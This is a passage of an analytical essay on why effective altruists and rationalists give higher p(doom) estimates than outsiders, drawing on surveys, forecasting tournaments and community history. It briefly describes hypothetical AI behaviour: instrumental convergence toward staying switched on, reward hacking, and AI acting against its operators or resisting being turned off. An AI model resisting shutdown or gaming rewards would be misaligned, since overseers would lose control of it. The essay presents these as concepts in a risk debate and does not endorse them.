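| William MacAskill | Member: co-founded Giving What We Can | 1–10% (2025) | Wikipedia gives no definition |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Some ties: former research adviser to MIRI | 99.9% or more (2024) | AI wipes out humanity within 100 years |
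| Paul Christiano | Some ties: former adviser to Open Philanthropy | About 50% (2023) | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Some ties: former adviser to Open Philanthropy | 25% (September 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio, deep-learning pioneer | Some ties: Open Philanthropy has funded his institute | 20% (July 2023) | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
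| Geoffrey Hinton | None known | 10–20% (October 2026) | AI causes human extinction in the coming decades |
| Lex Fridman, podcaster and computer scientist | None known | About 10% (June 2025) | Wikipedia gives no definition |
| Yann LeCun | None known | Under 0.01% (April 2024) | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out |
| Grady Booch, software engineer | None known | About 0% (December 2023) | As likely as all the oxygen in a room moving to one corner |

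The entries for Yudkowsky and Ord come from an AI Impacts compilation, which is more useful than most because it records the event and any deadline next to each number. Grace gave her estimate in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at an effective altruist conference. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports the 19%.

The table loosely fits the expected pattern. Nobody without known ties is above 20%, and no member is below 1%. But the pattern is fragile. Adding Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, would break it, since he has no well-known ties to either community and tweeted in December 2024 that his p(doom) was 50%. The grouping is also debatable, because Christiano has written on LessWrong and the EA Forum for years and could easily go in the top group.

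Some of the numbers also depend on which statement a compiler chooses. In April 2023 Christiano put the chance that humanity ruins its future at about 50%, and the chances of an AI takeover and of extinction at about 20% each. Wikipedia's headline figure for him is 50%. Alexander had listed him a month earlier at 10–20%.

Wikipedia lists Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, at 10–90%, and Alexander gave 50% "on a somewhat related question". The range comes from a 2022 post in which Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90% if transformative AI arrived very soon. He was describing which answers he thought overconfident, and he quite possibly had no particular number in mind.

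### Worried outsiders and relaxed members

Hinton is the best-known outsider with a high estimate. He made his career in neural-network research and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to a second Phoenix (凤凰网) report, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he told the Guardian that AI has a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the number had no scientific basis. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

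That reply suggests one shouldn't read much into the exact figure. Hinton has also attached the same 10–20% to different events. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, it is the chance that AI takes control from people, not that everyone dies. In 2024 he said he personally put the existential threat above 50%, but gave 10–20% to allow for people who thought it was lower.

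Hinton reached a high estimate without belonging to either community. About a quarter of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 also gave roughly 20% or more, so his estimate isn't unusual in the field. Bengio also became known through academic machine learning. He based his 20% estimate partly on a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that it would then turn against humanity or people would use it against humanity. Those two figures multiply to more than 25%, so he must have made some further allowance that lowered the result.

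MacAskill is the clearest example of a member with a low estimate. He has argued for years that the far future matters enormously, but Alexander lists him at 3%, below the median answer of 5% in the AI Impacts surveys. His later range of 1–10% includes that median. Ord's 10% is also lower than many members' figures, partly because it allows for the efforts he expected people to make against the danger. He wrote that assuming business as usual would have given a substantially higher number. He has also given a 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive in control of its future if something more intelligent arrives this century.

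Less famous members' estimates differ even more. *AI might kill everyone*, a post on the EA Forum, urges readers to give money or change careers because of AI, but puts p(doom) at only a few per cent. A commenter on the post guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million. The commenter started from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, around a million years, which suggests a risk of one in 100,000 per decade, and then divided that by a hundred. Hubinger's figure for the same event over about the same period is more than a million times higher.

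### How names and numbers get selected

Lists of estimates include only people who have given a number, and many people who think hard about AI risk don't have one. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he agreed to advise a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Climate change had always been his main worry. He mentions that some circles don't consider a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years an extreme position, though most mathematics departments presumably would.

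Giving a number is normal in the rationalist community, and the term p(doom) seems to have started in a 2009 LessWrong comment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people, in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Some critics think stating a p(doom) mainly signals that the speaker belongs to a group that takes the risk seriously. Surveys avoid some of this problem by asking every respondent for a number.

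Readers add to the selection bias when they decide whose estimates count. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter said they mostly listened to people who had shown they could reason seriously about weird futures, and couldn't think of any who put the risk below about 10%. Another participant named several such people and objected that the rule excludes anyone who thinks the danger is too small to be worth studying. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks tax policy matters most could ignore everyone who works on something else.

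Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that people often make forecasts to win attention or build a reputation, and that an estimate of 99.9% or zero does this better than one of 4%. On Wikipedia's list, which includes journalists, investors and outspoken sceptics, 10 of the 39 people (26%) give estimates of 70% or higher. Among the professionals at the 2026 Summit, who work on the problem, the share was 15%, even though the question there wasn't limited to AI. Wikipedia's list also has four people below 1%, while none of the Summit's published answers was below 5%.

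Selective publication could hide the gap between members and outsiders as well as exaggerate it. Suppose that half of 100 members think the risk is 20% and the other half think it is 5%, and that half of each camp publish a number. The published average is 12.5%, the same as the true one. Of 100 outsiders, 10 think the risk is 20% and 90 think it is 1%, so their true average is 2.9%. If five of the worried outsiders and three of the others publish, the published average for outsiders is about 12.9%. The true average for members is more than four times that for outsiders, but the published averages are nearly equal. Adding a few famous sceptics who put the risk at zero would restore some of the gap, whatever most outsiders think.

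The lists also keep old figures. Wikipedia dates the 5–50% estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but that is when an editor looked up the source, a LessWrong interview from May 2011. Christiano's 50% dates from 2023. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. That sounds more urgent, but it gives no percentage, so it can't replace the old entry.

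### How individual figures have moved

Lists are more useful for tracking one person's estimates over time, provided the question stays the same. Joe Carlsmith, for example, raised his estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from 5% in 2021 to over 10% in 2022. The estimate of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rose from about 20% to over 80% in the two years to December 2023.

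Aaronson's change is harder to interpret. His estimate went from 2% on Alexander's list to 5–50% in October 2026, and he started calling himself a rationalist in between. He says the newer range depends on the definition of doom, and it includes any scenario where humans doom themselves with AI playing a causal role. AI also changed a great deal over those three and a half years, so one can't tell how much of the increase came from the community's influence.

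Hinton's estimate has changed little since 2023, when he first spoke of a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe, but he now thinks the danger may be closer. He told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was a "not unreasonable" estimate and that saying 1% would be silly. In the same interview, as 凤凰网 reports, he said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less. If one treats those as deadlines, a 10% risk spread evenly over 40 years is about 0.26% a year, while over ten years it is about 1.05%, so the implied yearly risk could have risen fourfold even if his p(doom) stayed at 10%.

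## Whether better arguments explain the gap

The explanation most favourable to members is that they give higher estimates because they know sound arguments that most outsiders have never heard. If so, outsiders who learned these arguments would raise their estimates to roughly members' level, and would be right to do so. But a clever, mistaken argument could also raise the estimates of everyone who heard it, so exposure to arguments could explain the gap even if the arguments were unsound.

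If exposure to the arguments explained the whole gap between the median AI researcher's 5% and the 2026 Summit's 25%, learning them would have to multiply a typical outsider's odds by a little over six. If differences in wording account for most of the gap, and the true comparison is closer to 5% against 10%, learning the arguments would only have to double the odds.

If the hypothesis is right, outsiders who have heard the arguments should be more worried than those who haven't, and people should become more worried after hearing them. If sound arguments about AI also come with a better understanding of it, members should forecast AI's development more accurately than others on questions that can already be checked. But knowledge of the arguments could be correlated with worry for other reasons, and a persuasive but mistaken argument would also raise estimates. Only the forecasting record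 is evidence, though indirect, of whether the arguments are sound.

### What unworried researchers know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of AI experts' familiarity with the subject. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

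Only 21% of the AI experts in Field's survey said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but another 16% knew it a little, so the true share must be at least 37%.) A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, as were 41% with Markov random fields, a topic from ordinary machine-learning courses, and 77% with "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Not knowing that last term probably doesn't explain why someone is unworried about AI, since it's a proposal for what AI should aim at and not an argument that things will go wrong.

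The experts who knew the safety terms least were also the least concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. Those familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think future AIs would be tools without goals of their own (29%, compared with 41% of the others), but only about 23 people knew the term, so the difference amounts to only roughly three of them.

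A handful of professional safety researchers may account for most of the correlation. Field recruited most of them through a Cambridge fellowship, and there seem to have been only seven or eight, because every average Field reports for their beliefs is a multiple of one-seventh. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If nearly all of these safety researchers knew instrumental convergence well, and familiarity was unrelated to concern among everyone else, the correlation for the whole sample would still be about −0.2. The finding could therefore reflect little more than safety researchers' knowledge of their own field's terms and their belief that AI is dangerous.

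The unworried researchers may also have known the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the name. Among all respondents, 51% agreed with a similar claim, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Academics averaged 3.35 on that statement and safety researchers 3.71. The two groups differed much more on whether we can always turn AIs off (2.93 for academics and 1.29 for safety researchers), whether AGI is too far away to worry about (3.18 and 1.86) and whether existing machine-learning methods can produce it (2.40 and 3.57). Reading the literature on the off switch might well change an outsider's mind about it, but someone could know every argument about alignment and still expect AGI to take a century, because its timing is a question about technology.

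Concern could also lead people to learn the vocabulary, which would produce the same correlation. People rarely learn a term like "coherent extrapolated volition" without seeking out the topic, and those who find the first argument alarming are more likely to keep reading than those who find it weak. The economist Philip Trammell makes roughly this point about who keeps engaging with a subject. Field measured knowledge and concern at the same time, so the survey can't show which came first.

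The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning than the others. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to conclude that worry about AI comes from not knowing how it works, but that would be premature for the same reasons as the opposite conclusion.

Other surveys also suggest that the link is weak. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and found that those who had already heard of AI safety were a little more likely to accept two standard arguments for AI risk. In AI Impacts' far larger 2023 survey, respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. If outsiders' estimates were several times lower because they didn't know the arguments, that group's median should have been noticeably below the rest.

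### What happens when people hear the arguments

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He and Greg Kestin, the physicist who moderated the event, surveyed the audience before and after it for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

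About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. Attendees estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one and 54 didn't change.

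| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The hypothesis fits well with the finding that newcomers moved most, while people who had presumably heard the arguments before moved little. But if earlier exposure had worked the same way, the familiar groups should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between prior exposure and starting estimates. By the end of the evening, the less familiar people were more worried than the familiar ones.

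Self-selection may explain the odd starting point. A newcomer who attends an evening talk on a book with that title is probably already uneasy about AI, while an expert might come out of professional interest or to disagree. This makes the audience a poor sample for measuring the effect of past exposure, though the talk itself may still have had an effect.

The newcomers went from roughly 50% to 62%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The same multiplier would move a researcher who starts at 5% to about 8%, well short of the 25% at the Summit. But the newcomers spent only an hour in a lecture hall, while many members have spent years on the subject.

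There was no control group, so nobody knows how estimates would have changed after an hour on something else, or after filling in the same form twice. People who have just heard Soares argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. About half the audience isn't in the matched sample. The organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, when people who were surprised by it might have decided they hadn't known much before. Soares also helped evaluate his own talk. Giving a capable sceptic the same hour with a similar audience would help a lot. If estimates fell by six points, the Harvard result would mainly be evidence that audiences move towards the speaker's view.

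Gates's interviews were longer and more personal, lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates argued to each researcher that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers and got 82 replies. Gates (2022) reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 42 respondents (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said they had done something new at work because of it.

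The reported effect is surprisingly large for one conversation with a stranger. But the follow-up question was yes or no, so it's hard to know what the effect was. A researcher could have answered yes because AI safety people seemed more reasonable than expected, or because the arguments now seemed weaker. Gates also didn't record each researcher's p(doom) before and after the interview. Researchers who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of 0.49), which suggests that the answers reflected a real effect.

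Gates explained on LessWrong that the invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have made the sample less skewed towards people already concerned about it. But the response rate was very low, which probably biased the sample towards friendly people. This study had no comparison group either.

One of Gates's results mildly supports the idea that the arguments are good and not merely catchy. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of magnitude 0.37 among 67 people), and those who rejected them had published less influential work on average. One would expect the reverse if the arguments appealed mainly to people who didn't understand AI. But Gates tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a researcher can accept that an argument is valid and still have a p(doom) of 1%.

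Field's survey included a randomised experiment, which is a better design for measuring the effect of exposure. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages, assigned at random. The passages were Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of where AI is heading, and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

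Only 87 people answered the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. Some of the comments are more informative than the averages. One reader said there was no evidence, just dramatic storytelling. Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, since by that logic transistors would eventually be smaller than the smallest possible length. These readers had encountered an argument and thought it was bad, so lack of exposure was not the problem.

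*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger online experiments on a different question, whether warnings of extinction make people care less about AI's present problems. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK took part, and their concern about present problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. This is useful for deciding how to talk about AI, but one can't convert concern about present harms into a probability of catastrophe.

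*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise people, while jobs and children were the most likely. This could be because people find the case for extinction unconvincing, or because they believe it but feel that they can do nothing about it.

The strongest evidence against the view that people give lower estimates simply because they haven't heard the arguments comes from two forecasting studies. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament barely changed their estimates after months of argument with more worried experts, and the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up understood the opposing case well but remained unpersuaded. These forecasters were informed, though they may still have been wrong. The arguments might also move most AI researchers more than they moved these forecasters, who were unusually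 attached to base rates and had already put their views in writing.

### How well each group forecast AI's progress

Superforecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an early test that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which several groups predicted scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low. The superforecasters, recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, missed by the most. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, though the machine-learning researchers had improved by then. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

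The 2022 tournament produced the same ordering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (September 2025) gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
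| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four tests are far from independent, because all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved much faster than most people expected. Multiplying the ratios as if the tests were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the strength of the evidence is probably closer to the ratio for one question. Even the experts gave the Olympiad result less than one chance in ten.

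Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, extends the forecasting record to October 2026. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed that by July. Published AI researchers greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

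Steinhardt and Todd both group forecasters by profession or forecasting record, and none of these comparisons groups people by community. In the tournament, the experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an EA meetup, so their advantage on AI could come from community membership, technical knowledge or both. Their higher estimates of extinction are hard to interpret for the same reason.

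The tournament's climate questions suggest another possible explanation, that specialists expect fast progress in their own field. Domain experts thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters thought $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected almost twice as much carbon capture from the air as the superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. Expecting fast technological change made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

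Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came closer to scoring members' forecasts when it reviewed predictions for 2025 with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest. The AI Digest had recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Epoch calls this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community, so the group is a rough stand-in for members.

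The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. Their forecast was also close for a test of machine-learning research tasks, a little too high for a test of software repairs, and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. They were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

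No outsiders answered the same survey, but forecasts of FrontierMath scores can be loosely compared. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists predicted. The AI Digest's forecasters had predicted a higher score for the end of 2025, and they were right. However, the two surveys may have measured the score differently, and the AI Digest's forecasters probably followed AI more closely than the average panellist, whatever community they belonged to.

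Todd's forecast also shows that membership doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he is a member by almost any measure. The actual score reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. But Todd ranks *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Scott Alexander co-wrote, among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who isn't known as a member of either community, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics.

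Good forecasts of AI progress may not require much knowledge of the arguments for AI risk. Todd attributes his early mistakes partly to doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would continue. Across the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters on average did not beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend, a method that requires no opinion about alignment.

### Whether accurate forecasters were more worried

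The tournament allows a more direct check, because the same people made short-range forecasts and estimated the risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and various long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore support neither the idea that the people who understood the world best were the most worried, which should have produced a positive correlation, nor the idea that worry came from poor judgement, which should have produced a negative one.

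This result undercuts a common argument from each side. Sceptics can't cite the superforecasters' general record as proof that their low estimates are right, and worried experts can't claim that the accurate participants agreed with them. The test is fairly blunt, though, because the scores covered bioweapons, renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the total could hide a link between accuracy about AI and worry about it. Each person had also answered only some of the short-range questions, which makes individual scores noisy and pulls any correlation towards zero.

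The AI Digest survey has a similar result on a narrower subject. People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the rest did. Their forecasts scored very slightly worse, but Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be chance. Nearly everyone in the survey was worried about AI, though, so it can't show how worried and unworried people compare.

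To account for membership, the institute could easily compare the scores of AI experts who had attended an EA meetup with those of AI experts who hadn't, using only the AI questions. With around 30 AI experts, the result would be imprecise, but it would at least compare members with non-members who know the same subject.

### Why capabilities are only part of a p(doom)

Even if members had clearly forecast AI progress more accurately than non-members, that would support only part of their estimates of catastrophe. Benchmark results are mostly evidence about whether advanced AI will arrive within the period an estimate covers, and much weaker evidence about whether it would then cause a catastrophe.

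A hypothetical outsider gives advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, so their p(doom) is 2%. A hypothetical member gives 95% and 26%, for a p(doom) of about 25%. If several years of startling progress convince the outsider that the member was right about the technology's arrival, the outsider's p(doom) rises to 4.75%. Most of the disagreement remains, because progress such as a higher mathematics score doesn't show whether an AI system will act against the people who run it, or whether they could stop it.

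Even when told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at only a sixth of the AI experts' figure. In the 2023 follow-up, the two sides already agreed about how capable AI would probably become this century, but their probabilities of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

Benchmarks aren't even enough to settle when advanced AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards it. The evidence so far partly supports each of them, since AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than forecasters expected, but most forecasters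 were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

The speed of progress has some effect on the danger itself. If AI improves faster than expected, people have less time to learn how to control it, so somebody who underestimated the pace has a reason to reconsider how well society will cope. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Outsiders who were surprised by the last two years should probably raise their estimates, perhaps by more than the doubling in the invented example. How far depends on why they thought advanced AI would be safe. Faster progress removes a good part of any argument that relied on decades of preparation, but benchmark results do little to weaken the view that AI systems will simply do as they are told.

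## Founder effects and selective recruitment

Members could give higher estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe than outsiders even if neither side had better arguments. Later members inherit the topics and reading that a community's founders chose (a founder effect), and people who already worry about AI are more likely to join (a selection effect). After joining, people may also move their estimates towards those of members they respect without working through the reasons (deference).

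These mechanisms are hard to tell apart from the outside because a survey would record the same answer from members who reached it in different ways. Suppose three members all put the risk at 20%. One joined to give money to malaria charities, then read about AI because everyone else was reading about it. Another already believed 20% before hearing of LessWrong, and joined to find people who took the risk seriously. The third joined with an estimate of 3% and raised it because some impressive friends were at 30%.

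### A gap without any change of mind

Imagine 10,000 equally expert people. A thousand of them put the risk at 30% and the other 9,000 put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. A community then forms, and 20% of the worried people join but only 1% of the rest. The community has 200 worried members and 90 unworried ones:

(200 × 30% + 90 × 2%) ÷ 290 ≈ 21%

The 9,710 people who stay out average about 4%. Members' estimates are therefore about five times as high as non-members', the same ratio as between the 2026 Summit and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, although nobody has changed their mind. (The medians differ even more, at 30% and 2%, because each group has a large majority in one camp.)

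The example assumes that worried people are 20 times as likely to join, but a much smaller difference may be enough. Differences in wording inflate the measured gap, and the true ratio of members' average estimate to non-members' may be closer to two. That ratio requires worried people to be only about three times as likely to join. If 3% of worried people and 1% of others joined, members would average 9% and non-members a little under 5%. Paul Christiano thought a threefold effect was implausibly large for answering a survey about AI progress, but it seems quite modest for joining a community in which many people work on AI risk. About a quarter of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave roughly 20% or more, so there are also plenty of worried people to recruit.

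Deference can produce nearly the same average. Suppose instead that newcomers join for reasons unrelated to AI and their estimates average 4.8%. If each then revises their estimate by giving 20% weight to a founder who says 90% and 80% to their own view, the new average is 0.8 × 4.8% + 0.2 × 90%, or about 22%.

The distribution of answers would differ, though. With this much deference, even the least worried member would answer about 20%, whereas almost a third of members in the selection example still say 2%. Actual surveys of members contain many low answers. A quarter of the Summit's attendees said 14% or less, and one person in Bensinger's 2021 survey answered 2% to the misalignment question. These answers are evidence against everybody deferring heavily to one very worried person, but people could still be deferring by different amounts or to different people.

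### What the founders wrote and who read it

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays are the best-known early arguments that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and says that effective altruism has heavily influenced the field's direction. It credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning the philosophers' concerns into a technical research agenda. One of that paper's five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

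In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, thought people would almost certainly misuse it, and hoped superintelligent AI would arrive first. He founded the institute that became MIRI to build such an AI, but within a few years he decided that it would be dangerous by default. Shared fear of AI therefore doesn't fully explain how the first members came together, but later members joined a group that already had that fear.

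The LessWrong census gives some idea of the founders' reach. In *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024), 28.5% of respondents said they found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan-fiction novel. Another 16.3% came through a link on Scott Alexander's blog, and only 4.0% through an effective altruist site. The novel was still the largest source among people who had joined in the previous five years, at 21.5%. Of all respondents, 38.2% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and another 10.5% had read about three-quarters.

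LessWrong users have read a lot of the same material for an internet forum, though the census may overstate how much. The share who had read nearly all of the Sequences rose by about ten percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while the number of respondents fell from 3,083 to 186. Screwtape guesses that fewer people found the later survey, and that those who did were unusually keen on the site.

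Having read the Sequences doesn't mean agreeing with them, and the census totals don't show whether people who had read them were more worried. Comparing members by how they found the community could help separate selection from persuasion. People who came through the Harry Potter novel were probably less likely to have joined because they feared AI than people who came from a website about existential risk. If the novel's readers ended up just as worried, their worry more likely developed after they arrived. Screwtape could check this against the individual answers, preferably from a year when the catastrophe question didn't have a contradictory heading.

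Founders can also influence how later members picture the danger. Eric Drexler, whose forecasts about nanotechnology Yudkowsky cited in 1999, thinks AI safety's field-builders have spread an anthropomorphism "that approaches dogma". He means an unexamined assumption that every sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. He points out that AI systems, unlike animals, didn't evolve through a struggle to survive and reproduce. If he is right, people could reason carefully from the founders' picture and still estimate a probability of catastrophe that is much too high.

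### Student groups, careers and grants

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical student's path into the field today, which the researchers say is close to a real one. A computer science student who cares about ethics joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* there, and finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity. The student decides on a career reducing the risks from AI, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

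"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" examines four parts of the AI safety community: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It also describes the community's funding. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many organisations, media projects and individuals that expanded the community and its influence. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt later that year, but the community continued.

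Each step on the student's path selects people and may also change them. Students who find *Superintelligence* silly probably stop coming to meetings. Those who stay hear more arguments, make friends who believe them, and may eventually earn a salary that depends on the risk being real. When they later answer a survey as employees of an AI safety organisation, their p(doom) reflects both the selection and these influences.

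Some recruiters explicitly look for people like themselves. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post on field-building, describes the reasoning that someone who brings in "two other people like me" has doubled their impact, but adds that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research. Such recruiters will tend to find people who were already inclined to agree with them.

Others may accept the conclusion without following the argument. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and believe the conclusions anyway, some even after noticing that they are confused. The post doesn't estimate how often this happens, but a rise in p(doom) after a reading group wouldn't show that its members had found the arguments convincing.

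The community also relies less on outside checks than most research fields do. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Ahmed and colleagues, whose work, by its summary, found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture.

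All this makes it easier for a few people's estimates to spread. But Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's practices, not how its members' estimates changed, so their work shows how influence could spread without measuring how much it did. The term "monoculture" also describes members' priorities better than their estimates. They largely agree that AI risk deserves attention, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from below 1% to nearly 100%.

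### Who stays for the whole argument

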